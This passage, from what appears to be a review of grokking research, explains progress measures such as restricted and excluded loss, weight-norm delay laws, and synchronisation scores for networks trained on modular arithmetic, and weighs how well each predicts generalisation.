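Two of the ablations become progress measures when researchers repeat them at each checkpoint.

**Restricted loss** is the loss computed from only the known circuit's contribution to the output. To measure it, Nanda and colleagues split the output scores into waves and kept only the constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. Restricted loss falls when the circuit could solve the task without interference from the rest of the output.

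**Excluded loss** is the training loss after removing the circuit's contribution, which here means deleting the key frequencies and keeping the rest. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, as a list of zeros with a single 1 would be, so deleting five of the 56 should hardly affect them. If the network relies on the circuit, the deletion should raise the loss a lot.

Excluded loss is measured on the training data because memorised answers help only on examples that the network has trained on. On those examples, a low excluded loss means the network can answer correctly by memorisation alone, and a rising one means it is coming to rely on the circuit. On unseen pairs, the network would do badly without the circuit at every stage of training, so the measure could not track the shift from memorisation to the circuit.

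Nanda and colleagues also followed two simpler quantities. One was the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, which they applied to the strengths of the frequencies in the embedding and the output weights. With n strengths sorted from smallest (x₁) to largest (xₙ), it is

G = sum of (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ ÷ (n × sum of xᵢ)

It is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if one dominates. If five of 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest were absent, it would be 1 − 5/56, or 0.91. The other quantity was the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay pushes down.

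### Three phases of training

In the main run, these measures divided training into three phases.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

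During memorisation, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. The network was fitting its training pairs without the frequencies it would later use.

Circuit formation took 8,000 epochs, and neither the training loss nor the test loss showed it. Excluded loss rose while the training loss stayed flat, so the circuit was gradually replacing memorised answers on the training pairs. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly over the same period, which Nanda and colleagues took as a sign that weight decay drives the change, since the circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does.

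The test loss dropped only in the cleanup phase, when the sum of squared weights fell sharply and the remains of memorisation disappeared. The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had built the circuit. Later work has studied in detail why the remains take so long to clear.

Excluded loss gave the clearest early signal of the four measures, because it began rising thousands of epochs before the test loss moved. Restricted loss also moved early, though its slope changed when grokking began. The Gini coefficient rose mostly during cleanup, while the test loss fell.

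A comparison run without weight decay never generalised, and its excluded loss never rose. An alarm based on excluded loss would therefore not have gone off, but one run is not enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

### Measures that need the finished network

The main objection to restricted and excluded loss is that both require a list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. Someone watching the run at epoch 1,400 would not have known to track 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Another run's list would not have helped much either. The other four seeds ended up with these frequencies:

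- 2, 9, 19 and 31
- 40, 44 and 53
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggested computing a separate excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest, which requires no information from the end of the run. They reported that the curves looked broadly similar. This method still requires knowing that the network will solve the task with waves, which somebody had to discover in an earlier network. It could therefore be used to monitor new runs on a familiar task, but it would not help with an ability whose mechanism nobody has studied.

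In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network's starting weights determine the frequencies it learns. They studied a simpler network with one layer of hidden neurons and no attention. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, each with some strength and phase (how far the wave is shifted). After training, each neuron has a single frequency, and the phase of its output weights is twice the phase φ of its input weights.

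The doubling follows from how such a neuron multiplies. Suppose it adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the result. The square contains the product

2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b))

The useful wave, the one in a + b, has phase 2φ, so the output weights must have that phase too. He et al. proved that all the frequencies in a neuron grow at once, and that one that starts out strong and close to this phase alignment comes to dominate. In principle, one could therefore predict each neuron's frequency before training.

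The proof assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their input. It covers early training on all input pairs, where grokking doesn't occur. Predicting each neuron's frequency also doesn't necessarily show which frequencies matter to the whole network. In He and colleagues' main experiment, which used 512 neurons and addition modulo 23, all 11 possible frequencies remained.

There is weaker evidence of an early advantage in Nanda and colleagues' own setting. The discussion of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* mentions an animation of an embedding that ends up as a circle. Along the same two directions, the embedding was already roughly circular before training, but one can choose those directions only after training.

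Even with the right frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the transition would come. Their five runs all finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 but completed the later phases at different times. An alarm triggered by the start of circuit formation would have gone off at about the same epoch in every run, so it could not have been used to predict which network would generalise first. In later experiments, researchers searched larger sets of runs for signals that could predict this.

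### Other seeds, data sizes and architectures

The account still fit well when Nanda and colleagues changed the details of training. Training runs with the other four random seeds went through the same three phases. In each run, deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to at least 6.5, and deleting all the other frequencies lowered it.

Every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the wave algorithm, but the delay before generalisation varied with the amount of training data and the modulus. With 30 to 50 per cent of the pairs for training, the networks grokked. With 60 per cent or more they generalised immediately, and with 10 or 20 per cent they did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Addition modulo 109 behaved like the original task. For addition modulo 53, the networks needed five times as much weight decay to generalise. For addition modulo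 401, networks trained on 30 per cent of the pairs generalised immediately, probably because that is more than 48,000 examples.

Two-layer transformers also used the reverse-engineered algorithm, and their excluded loss rose fairly smoothly before they grokked. But their loss curves were harder to read because training was unstable.

A researcher who relied on the Gini coefficient alone could easily miss the algorithm in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay could still grok, and waves at their key frequencies explained 71 to 89 per cent of the variance in their scores. Yet the Gini coefficient of their embeddings was only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks with weight decay. They had learned a version of the algorithm without concentrating the embedding on a few frequencies.

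The sum of squared weights is also unreliable, because it can either rise or fall before test loss drops sharply. He and colleagues trained their network on 75 per cent of the pairs so that it grokked, and its weights were still growing when the drop came. They started to shrink only later, in a slow final stage of improvement. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights had been shrinking for thousands of epochs before the drop.

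He and colleagues measured sparsity separately for each neuron, by dividing the sum of the fourth powers of its Fourier coefficients by the square of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, and 1/n if n coefficients are equal and the rest are zero. If each neuron has a single frequency, this measure is high even when the network as a whole contains every frequency, whereas the Gini coefficient of the whole network would stay low.

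### Other kinds of modular arithmetic

Nanda and colleagues also trained small transformers on five-digit addition and two token-sequence tasks. All three tasks produced grokking when training examples were scarce, but they did not build circuit-based measures for these tasks. Restricted and excluded loss, as they defined them, apply only to modular addition.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested how far the Fourier approach extends to other operations modulo 97. Because they had no exact algorithm for most of them, they defined two measures directly on the waves in the weights:

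- Fourier frequency density is the share of wave components with more than half the strength of the strongest one. It is low when a few frequencies dominate.
- Fourier coefficient ratio compares the cosine and sine parts of each frequency, dividing the smaller by the larger, and averages over frequencies. It is low when the waves are mostly cosines or mostly sines.

For addition and subtraction, the density fell as the network grokked and the ratio stayed high. For multiplication, only the ratio fell. The density stayed at its maximum of 1 because the network used all frequencies equally, so someone looking for a few dominant frequencies, as in addition, would have seen no progress.

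The structure is probably still there, but in a different order. As *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) explains, the non-zero numbers modulo a prime also form a cycle under multiplication. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, so the numbers fit on a circle in this order. Listing the numbers in their usual order spreads this circular pattern evenly over all frequencies, which matches what Furuta and colleagues saw. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) directly constructs weights that solve modular multiplication, and its trained networks learned similar ones.

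Other operations have no such simple description. When trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, Furuta and colleagues' networks grokked (a + b)² but not a² + ab + b², which does not factorise. For the second expression, the density never changed and the weights had no clear pattern. Even where the two measures worked, they changed at almost the same time as test accuracy levelled off, so they are better at identifying which kind of solution a network has found than at giving early warning.

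### How general the algorithm is

Nanda and colleagues' description of the algorithm has been disputed. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that some transformers use a different method, depending on how their attention works. They called Nanda and colleagues' network a "clock", which multiplies waves to get the angle of the sum. A "pizza" network instead averages the two points on the circle. The direction of the average is halfway between the two points, so it also gives the sum, but the average moves towards the centre as the points get further apart.

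Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of networks trained on addition modulo 59 and concluded that the two types are nearly the same. In both, the inputs to the neurons of a given frequency formed a flat disc, as expected from adding two points on a circle. This was true even of a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. On this account, the neurons receive sums of waves, and most of the multiplication happens in their non-linear response.

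This disagreement matters less for restricted and excluded loss than it would for a measure based on how the attention heads multiply. Both losses use the network's final scores, which contain waves in a + b on either account.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for a more abstract algorithm that different networks share. They studied MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and compared the networks' solution to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the groups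 overlap at the right answer.

They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. The networks in Nanda and colleagues' five runs used three to five frequencies. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding tend instead to use every available frequency.

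Researchers have found the same waves in quite different networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in a network that reads its inputs one at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that receives two images standing for numbers and has to produce the image for their sum. The generator's MLP contained the same products of waves as step 2 of the algorithm. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the single-frequency pattern to tasks such as adding modulo 3 and modulo 5 at the same time.

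The evidence is weaker for operations in which order matters, such as combining two ways of shuffling a list. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve these tasks with a generalisation of the wave algorithm, but Stander and colleagues found a different kind of circuit in networks trained under identical conditions. This disagreement between two careful teams matters because a circuit-based measure depends on a correct description of the circuit.

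Training does not always give a neuron a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on the complete addition table without weight decay. With some starting weights, the neuron soon becomes inactive for every input and stops learning. With others, it stays active but memorises a single entry in the table. In the simplest versions of both cases, its weights end up spread equally over all frequencies. Ordinary random initialisation has a positive probability of producing starting weights that prevent a single-frequency outcome. The proof does not contradict the results for larger networks, since one neuron could never learn the whole table, but it does mean that the single-frequency pattern depends on the type of neuron and its starting weights as well as on the task.

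## Why test accuracy lags behind the finished circuit

The test loss in Nanda and colleagues' main run dropped only when the remaining memorisation disappeared. Explaining the length of the delay therefore requires knowing why that memorisation fades and how quickly.

### Two competing logits

A logit is the score a network gives to one possible answer before it converts the scores into probabilities. Memorisation raises the logit of the right answer on training examples, but on an unseen example it may raise the logit of a wrong answer.

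The numbers below are an illustration, not experimental results. Suppose there are only two answers, and a finished general circuit always adds 6 to the right one. On one unseen input, the memorising circuit initially adds 10 to the wrong one, and weight decay reduces that contribution by 0.1 per cent per step. The probability of the right answer is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(wrong logit − right logit))

| Steps | Right logit | Wrong logit | Probability of right answer |
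|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10.0 | 2% |
| 250 | 6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 500 | 6 | 6.1 | 48% |
| 750 | 6 | 4.7 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 1.4 | 99% |

The network's answer changes from wrong to right after about 510 steps, although the general circuit stays the same throughout. If the memorising contribution shrank half as fast, the change would take about 1,020 steps. The training loss would not reveal this change, because on a training example both contributions add to the right answer's logit. That logit falls from 16 to 7.4, but the loss stays below 0.001.

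### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

The illustration assumes that only the memorising circuit shrinks, but weight decay reduces every weight by the same proportion. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference between the circuits to their efficiency. An efficient circuit produces large logits from a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

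Even when a network gets every training answer right, larger logits still lower the training loss by making the network more confident. Weight decay limits this growth by shrinking the weights. An efficient circuit raises the logits more for the same increase in its weights, so training strengthens it while the less efficient circuit fades.

On this account, grokking occurs under three conditions: the network can fit its training data either by memorising or with a general circuit, the general circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training could change only the tables' strengths. The general table was right on all inputs, while the memorising table was right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the test inputs. The simulation grokked when all three conditions held. When the researchers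 made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, it fell without a delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

The theory predicts that in real networks, the amount of training data affects which circuit training favours. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it should need more weight as the dataset grows. A general circuit already handles new examples, so it should need no more. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and below that size training favours the memorising circuit.

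Varma and colleagues checked this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorise, and compared them with networks whose logits came almost entirely from the wave algorithm. With more examples, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, while the wave-algorithm networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably between random seeds, so the critical size differs from run to run.

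### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency determines which circuit a network uses, then removing training data should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset until they generalised perfectly, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking.

Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. The theory also predicted that final accuracy would not depend on the strength of weight decay, because changing the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient. The curves for different strengths almost coincided, and the researchers found similar results on other tasks. Because of ungrokking, a developer also cannot assume that a circuit will last once it has formed, since later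 training on narrower data may favour memorisation again.

In theory, training near the critical size can either settle on one circuit or keep a mixture of both. A mixture would produce semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one with 83 per cent test accuracy. Many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy, or passed through several plateaus, before generalising fully. They suspect that many of the semi-grokked runs would also have generalised fully with more training, so semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking.

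The account is incomplete because networks can grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may also tend to produce efficient circuits. They do not explain why general circuits take longer to learn. They expect language models to contain many circuits that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency, in which case there may be no single sharp shift from memorisation to generalisation.

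### Weight norm and the length of the delay

Efficiency explains which circuit wins but gives no formula for how long that takes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, derived one from the weight norm. They found that small networks of weights, in the sense of a low norm, cannot fit the training data, while at high norms there are many solutions that fit it without generalising. Test loss is lowest near an intermediate norm, w_c. A network that starts at a higher norm, w₀, quickly fits the training data and then drifts down as its weights decay. If the norm shrinks at rate γ, it is w₀ × e^(−γt) after time t, so

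delay ≈ ln(w₀ ÷ w_c) ÷ γ

Starting at twice w_c gives a delay of 0.69/γ, and starting at four times w_c gives 1.39/γ. Halving γ doubles the delay.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on ordinary tasks by enlarging the starting weights and using little training data. Normally, a network that classifies handwritten digits generalises without a delay. With larger starting weights and 1,000 training images instead of 60,000, it fitted the training images quickly and improved on new ones much later. A network that judged film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps. Grokking also appeared in a network that predicted a property of molecules, though it was generally milder outside modular arithmetic.

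In modular addition, generalisation is delayed even with the usual starting weights, because memorisation makes the weight norm grow. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together. When the norm was free to change, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over a roughly hundredfold range, but some random seeds consistently took longer than others.

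Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tried to turn this kind of formula into a forecast. They start counting when training accuracy reaches 99 per cent, and their law has the form

delay ≈ constant × ln(squared norm at memorisation ÷ squared norm after grokking) ÷ (learning rate × weight decay)

The proof assumes that the network behaves almost linearly once it has memorised. Across 293 runs, the delay varied roughly as the law predicts, and forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were off by 35 per cent on average.

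The law predicts differences between training settings much better than differences between individual runs. In ten runs that differed only in their random seed, the actual delays ranged from 800 to 1,400 steps. Their correlation with the predicted delays, calculated from the figures Truong and colleagues list, is only about 0.02, even though the predictions were made in hindsight, using each run's measured rate of decay and final norm. The recorded times are all multiples of 200 steps, which makes the comparison less precise but probably doesn't explain such a low correlation.

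### Holding the norm fixed

Norm and delay could be linked simply because weight decay affects both. To test this, the same research group controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026). They trained MLPs on addition modulo 59 and noted the norm at which the networks normally generalised. In new runs, once the network had memorised the training data, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. Each median below comes from 16 seeds.

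| Norm, as a multiple of the usual value | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Each increase of 0.15 roughly tripled the time up to 1.15, and the growth slowed beyond about 1.25. The networks generalised at whichever norm the researchers imposed, so they did not have to reach a threshold norm.

None of the runs at 1.30 generalised within 20,000 steps. An earlier version of the experiment stopped there, which wrongly suggested that a high norm prevents grokking. Stopping slow runs too soon could also distort a test of an early-warning measure, because researchers would count a correct alarm as a false one.

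The experiments also qualify the claim that the starting norm controls the delay, because in this task the delay depends on the norm over a long stretch of training. When Truong and colleagues started networks at a low norm and did not intervene again, the norm returned to its usual path and the networks generalised at the usual time. Rescaling the weights once during training also had little effect.

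The effect of a high norm on the circuits is less clear. Rescaling changes the weights of both the general and memorising circuits, so a high norm might preserve memorised answers, slow the growth of the general circuit, or both. Truong and colleagues found that the embedding became concentrated on a few frequencies around the time the norm fell, but they did not intervene on the circuits.

The norm is also a poor predictor of when a network will generalise if the network uses layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through it so that the overall size of many weights hardly matters. In a transformer with layer normalisation, holding the norm of one group of weights high at most doubled the time to generalisation. Without layer normalisation, a high total norm again caused long delays. Most current language models use some form of normalisation, so their total weight norm would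 probably be little help in predicting when they will generalise.

Weight decay itself still has a large effect in such networks. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers with layer normalisation on addition modulo 97. Raising weight decay twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2.0, cut the time to generalise from 1,090 epochs to 83. This thirteenfold reduction is somewhat less than the twentyfold reduction an inverse law predicts. With very little weight decay, almost no runs generalised, and at a setting of 10, the attention heads all collapsed into the same pattern.

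### Another division into phases

A network can generalise without its norm falling first, as happened in a small network that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23. That network also went through different phases from those Nanda and colleagues described.

He and colleagues used their sparsity measure to track how far each neuron had settled on a single frequency. They also tracked phase alignment, or how closely a neuron's output phase ψ matched twice its input phase φ, by taking the average over all neurons of

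|sin(2φ − ψ)|

This is 0 when the phases are aligned, though it is also 0 when they are exactly opposed.

Both measures improved a lot during memorisation, which lasted about 2,200 steps. By the end of it, each neuron already had a leading frequency, mixed with weaker ones that helped fit the training pairs. Test accuracy was then about 70 per cent, but only because the network treats a + b and b + a identically and most test pairs were in the training set in reverse order. It got all the other test pairs wrong.

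Generalisation then came in two phases. Until about step 10,000, the leading frequencies kept growing as the network reduced its training loss, while weight decay removed the weaker ones. After that, the training loss was too small to have much influence, and weight decay slowly removed what was left.

| Part of training | Transformer, addition modulo 113 | MLP, addition modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
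| Early | Memorisation without the later key frequencies | Memorisation, with leading frequencies already emerging |
| Middle | Circuit formation: weights shrink, test loss stays flat | First generalisation phase: weights grow, test loss drops sharply |
| Late | Cleanup: weights shrink quickly, test loss drops | Second generalisation phase: weights shrink, test accuracy creeps up to 100% |

In the smaller network, the circuit began forming during memorisation, and most of the cleanup happened while the circuit was still growing, with no long hidden phase between memorisation and cleanup. The network's memorised answers also came from unwanted frequencies in the same neurons that computed the general solution, so describing two separate circuits is a simplification. Some of the differences may arise because He and colleagues trained on a much larger share of the pairs.

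### The limits of measuring only the general circuit

A measure of the general circuit alone cannot predict when the network will generalise if the timing depends on how fast the memorised contribution decays. In the two-logit illustration, the circuit's strength is 6 whether the answer changes after 510 steps or 1,020. Restricted loss has this limitation because it measures only the circuit. Excluded loss gives more information about memorisation, since it measures how well the network could still answer its training examples without the circuit. To predict the timing, researchers would also need to know how strongly memorisation affects unseen inputs and how quickly that effect is shrinking.

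*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that existing measures describe the properties of weights after weight decay has made them small, without proving that small weights must have those properties. In its analysis, weight decay makes the embeddings of the numbers more evenly spaced, but grokking also requires training examples that are spread widely enough over the addition table.

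To test this, they kept a square block of the table for addition modulo 97 out of the training set. They trained on 30 per cent of the remaining pairs and tested on all the others. Test accuracy peaked at 100 per cent with no block removed, 99 per cent with a block about 30 numbers wide, and 57 per cent with one about 60 wide. Removing about two-thirds of the table's rows eliminated grokking. A larger gap also left fewer training examples, so the layout of the data may not be the only cause. Still, the results suggest that a signal of approaching generalisation may not show how complete it will be.

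The objection has less force against restricted and excluded loss, because Nanda and colleagues had shown by ablation that the finished network depends on the frequencies those losses track. Gu and colleagues' own alternative is the average distance between the embeddings of successive numbers:

average over all i of ‖embedding of (i + 1) − embedding of i‖

This measure needs no list of key frequencies. In one-layer transformers it closely followed the test loss for four different moduli, so it gives little advance warning. The measure also shrinks whenever the embeddings shrink, even if their arrangement stays the same. Gu and colleagues found that in transformers with more layers, it kept falling while test accuracy swung sharply up and down.

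## Early signals of grokking put to the test

Restricted and excluded loss can only track a circuit that researchers have already found in a fully trained network. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that grokking is approaching that require less knowledge of the circuit, or none. Several of these signals change before test accuracy rises. It is harder to show that they don't also change in networks that never generalise, or that they help predict when a particular network will generalise.

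### Neurons that agree on a frequency

*Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* (Sivasankar, 2026) measured how far the neurons in a network's MLP share one frequency. The method assumes that the network uses waves, as in the algorithm for modular addition, but doesn't need a list of key frequencies. At each checkpoint, it averages each neuron's activation over all input pairs with the same sum. For addition modulo 97, this gives 97 averages per neuron, one for each possible answer. A Fourier transform of these averages then gives the neuron's strongest frequency.

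Suppose there are F possible frequencies, and the most popular one is the strongest for a share s of the neurons. The score, which Sivasankar called the frequency synchronisation degree, is

synchronisation = (s − 1/F) ÷ (1 − 1/F)

The score is 1 if all neurons have the same strongest frequency and 0 if they are spread evenly over all frequencies. There are 48 frequencies modulo 97, so if 60 per cent of the neurons share the same strongest frequency, the score is 0.59.

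The first version of the paper covered nine runs on modular addition, with five moduli. In all nine, the score passed 0.80 before the network grokked. The lead ranged from 500 to 3,000 steps and averaged 1,722, but Sivasankar saved checkpoints only every 500 steps, so the shortest leads were just one checkpoint long. The paper called synchronisation the earliest available predictor of the circuit's formation and claimed direct evidence that it helped cause grokking.

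Later in 2026, Sivasankar posted a revised version under the title *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*. It withdraws both claims and lists what was wrong with the evidence.

### Faults in the first version

The significance test could not have failed. Sivasankar shuffled the neurons' strongest frequencies among them 1,000 times and recalculated the score each time, to check whether a score might arise by chance. But the score depends only on how many neurons have each frequency as their strongest, which shuffling doesn't change. If frequency 14 is strongest in six neurons out of ten, it is still strongest in six out of ten after any shuffle. The shuffled scores were identical apart from rounding errors.

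The causal claim rested on an experiment in which Sivasankar took a network at step 1,000, when its score was 0.84, and continued training it with different amounts of weight decay. The network grokked 3,000 steps later with the usual amount, 1,500 steps later with double, and 1,000 steps later with triple. The result fits the idea that the delay depends on how fast the memorising circuit decays, but the experiment never changed synchronisation. Testing whether synchronisation matters would require preventing the neurons from converging on a frequency, or making them converge sooner, without changing the rest of training.

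In modular multiplication, synchronisation came 10,000 steps after grokking, and Sivasankar concluded that the early signal did not apply to that operation. However, the analysis had again averaged activations over pairs with the same sum, although the answer in multiplication is the product.

The first version also did not account for memorisation. In its main run, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs by step 1,000, while the paper listed synchronisation at step 1,500. If preceding grokking is enough to make something a predictor, then memorisation was an earlier predictor than synchronisation. The listed step was also doubtful, because the paper gave a score of 0.84 at step 1,000, already above the threshold of 0.80.

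### Why the order of the answers matters

For the revised version, Sivasankar trained 20 networks on each of nine tasks. Three were multiplication with different moduli. The other six used groups, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, in which combining any two elements gives another element of the group. Checkpoints were now 100 steps apart, and a network counted as synchronised once its score stayed above 0.50 for 500 steps.

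Multiplication shows most clearly how a measure can miss structure. Multiplying modulo 7 amounts to adding exponents of 3, or discrete logarithms. For example, 3³ is 6 modulo 7, so the discrete logarithm of 6 is 3. A network can therefore multiply with the same waves it would use to add, as long as the waves run over these exponents.

Here are two made-up neurons that do this, one following a cosine and the other a sine:

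| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Activation of neuron A | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation of neuron B | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

In this order, both neurons complete exactly one wave, so they share frequency 1 and count as synchronised. In numerical order, from answer 1 to answer 6, neuron A's activations are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1. They change sign at every step, so its strongest frequency is 3. Neuron B's are 0, 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87, 0, and its strongest frequency is still 1. The neurons no longer appear synchronised, even though each answer's activations are the same as before.

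The order of the answers determines the basis, which is the set of waves used to describe the activations. Sivasankar calculated the score for each multiplication network with the answers ordered by discrete logarithm, by numerical value and at random. In 59 of the 60 networks, the discrete-logarithm score reached the threshold before the other two. The other scores also detected some structure, but often only after the network had generalised.

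This is stronger evidence than a score changing before grokking, because all three scores came from the same activations. Memorisation and the general progress of training were the same for each, so they cannot explain why the scores differed. The result also supports the view that the choice of basis caused the flat curve that Furuta and colleagues found for multiplication.

### Untrained networks as the comparison

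To tell whether a score is high, one needs to compare it with the scores of untrained networks, because random noise gives a misleadingly low baseline. Modulo 97, in discrete-logarithm order, 95 per cent of noise profiles score below 0.02. For untrained networks, the 95 per cent threshold is 0.24, and the highest of 200 scored 0.37. A score of 0.20 would therefore look highly significant against noise, although many networks reach it before training starts.

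Sivasankar suggests that the averaging step may be responsible. Averaging over all inputs with the same answer can produce waves even when a neuron's weights are random. The revised paper does not test this explanation, but a comparison with untrained networks controls for the effect whatever its cause.

Untrained networks also score differently in different orders. Their 95 per cent level is 0.24 in discrete-logarithm order but only 0.05 in numerical order. A shared threshold of 0.50 therefore favours the discrete-logarithm score, which has to rise by 0.26, while the numerical score has to rise by 0.45. To correct for this, Sivasankar repeated the comparison with a separate threshold for each order, set the same amount above its untrained level. The discrete-logarithm score still crossed its threshold first in at least 16 of 20 networks, for every modulus and every amount tested.

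The same check overturned one result, for the group of 32 symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon. The group's own basis had reached the fixed threshold before random orders in 18 of 19 networks, but with equal rises there was no significant difference. Those networks put about half of their structure into patterns that the score leaves out.

Small scoring choices also affected the results. On another group, synchronisation came before grokking in 6 of 20 networks under the original rule, which wrongly split neurons with the same frequency between two labels. After Sivasankar corrected this, the count rose to 17. It then fell to 10 when the score also had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps. A paper that reported only one of these counts could have misled readers about how often synchronisation comes first.

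### An early signal with little predictive value

In the rerun, memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and on every task its average lead was longer than that of synchronisation. But all the runs on a given task memorised at the same checkpoint, so the timing of memorisation could not distinguish between them. A signal can therefore appear reliably and long before grokking without helping to predict which network will grok first.

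Synchronisation did only slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.18 between its timing and that of grokking across all tasks. Within single tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.53, and the highest value was not significant after correcting for testing nine tasks.

The errors in steps are more informative, and they show that waiting for synchronisation made the forecast worse in eight of the nine tasks. On one of the larger groups, the grokking times had a standard deviation of 208 steps, while the gap between synchronisation and grokking had a standard deviation of 816. Someone who ignored the measure and guessed the average grokking time would typically have been about 200 steps out, compared with about 800 for someone who waited for synchronisation and added the average lead.

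The revised paper makes no causal claim, and the synchronised neurons may not be central to the computation. In one earlier run on modular addition, removing the layer the score covers reduced accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component reduced it by at least 88 points. Sivasankar concludes that, to predict grokking, a measure would also have to track the decay of the memorising solution.

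### Signals that do not involve the circuit

Other researchers have tried signals that don't depend on assumptions about waves. The one that takes the least compute uses only the training loss. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that the loss oscillated early in networks that later grokked. They removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of the loss curve and measured the energy of the remainder, roughly the sum of its squared values.

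They did this for small transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and drew one heat map of the early energy for each combination and another of its accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. The maps looked similar, which suggests that early oscillations could show whether a combination is worth training for longer. But the learning rate and weight decay could easily affect both maps, so to be useful, the signal would have to predict more than those two settings already do. It also isn't designed to predict when a network will grok.

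Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured how neurons share information. Sometimes a group carries information that none of its members has alone. If x₁ and x₂ are random bits, each +1 or −1, and x₃ is their product, any two of the three are unrelated, but together they determine the third. Information theorists call this synergy. In the opposite case, redundancy, several neurons carry the same information. Clauw and colleagues calculated

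Ω = (n − 2) × H(all) + sum over j of [H(j) − H(all except j)]

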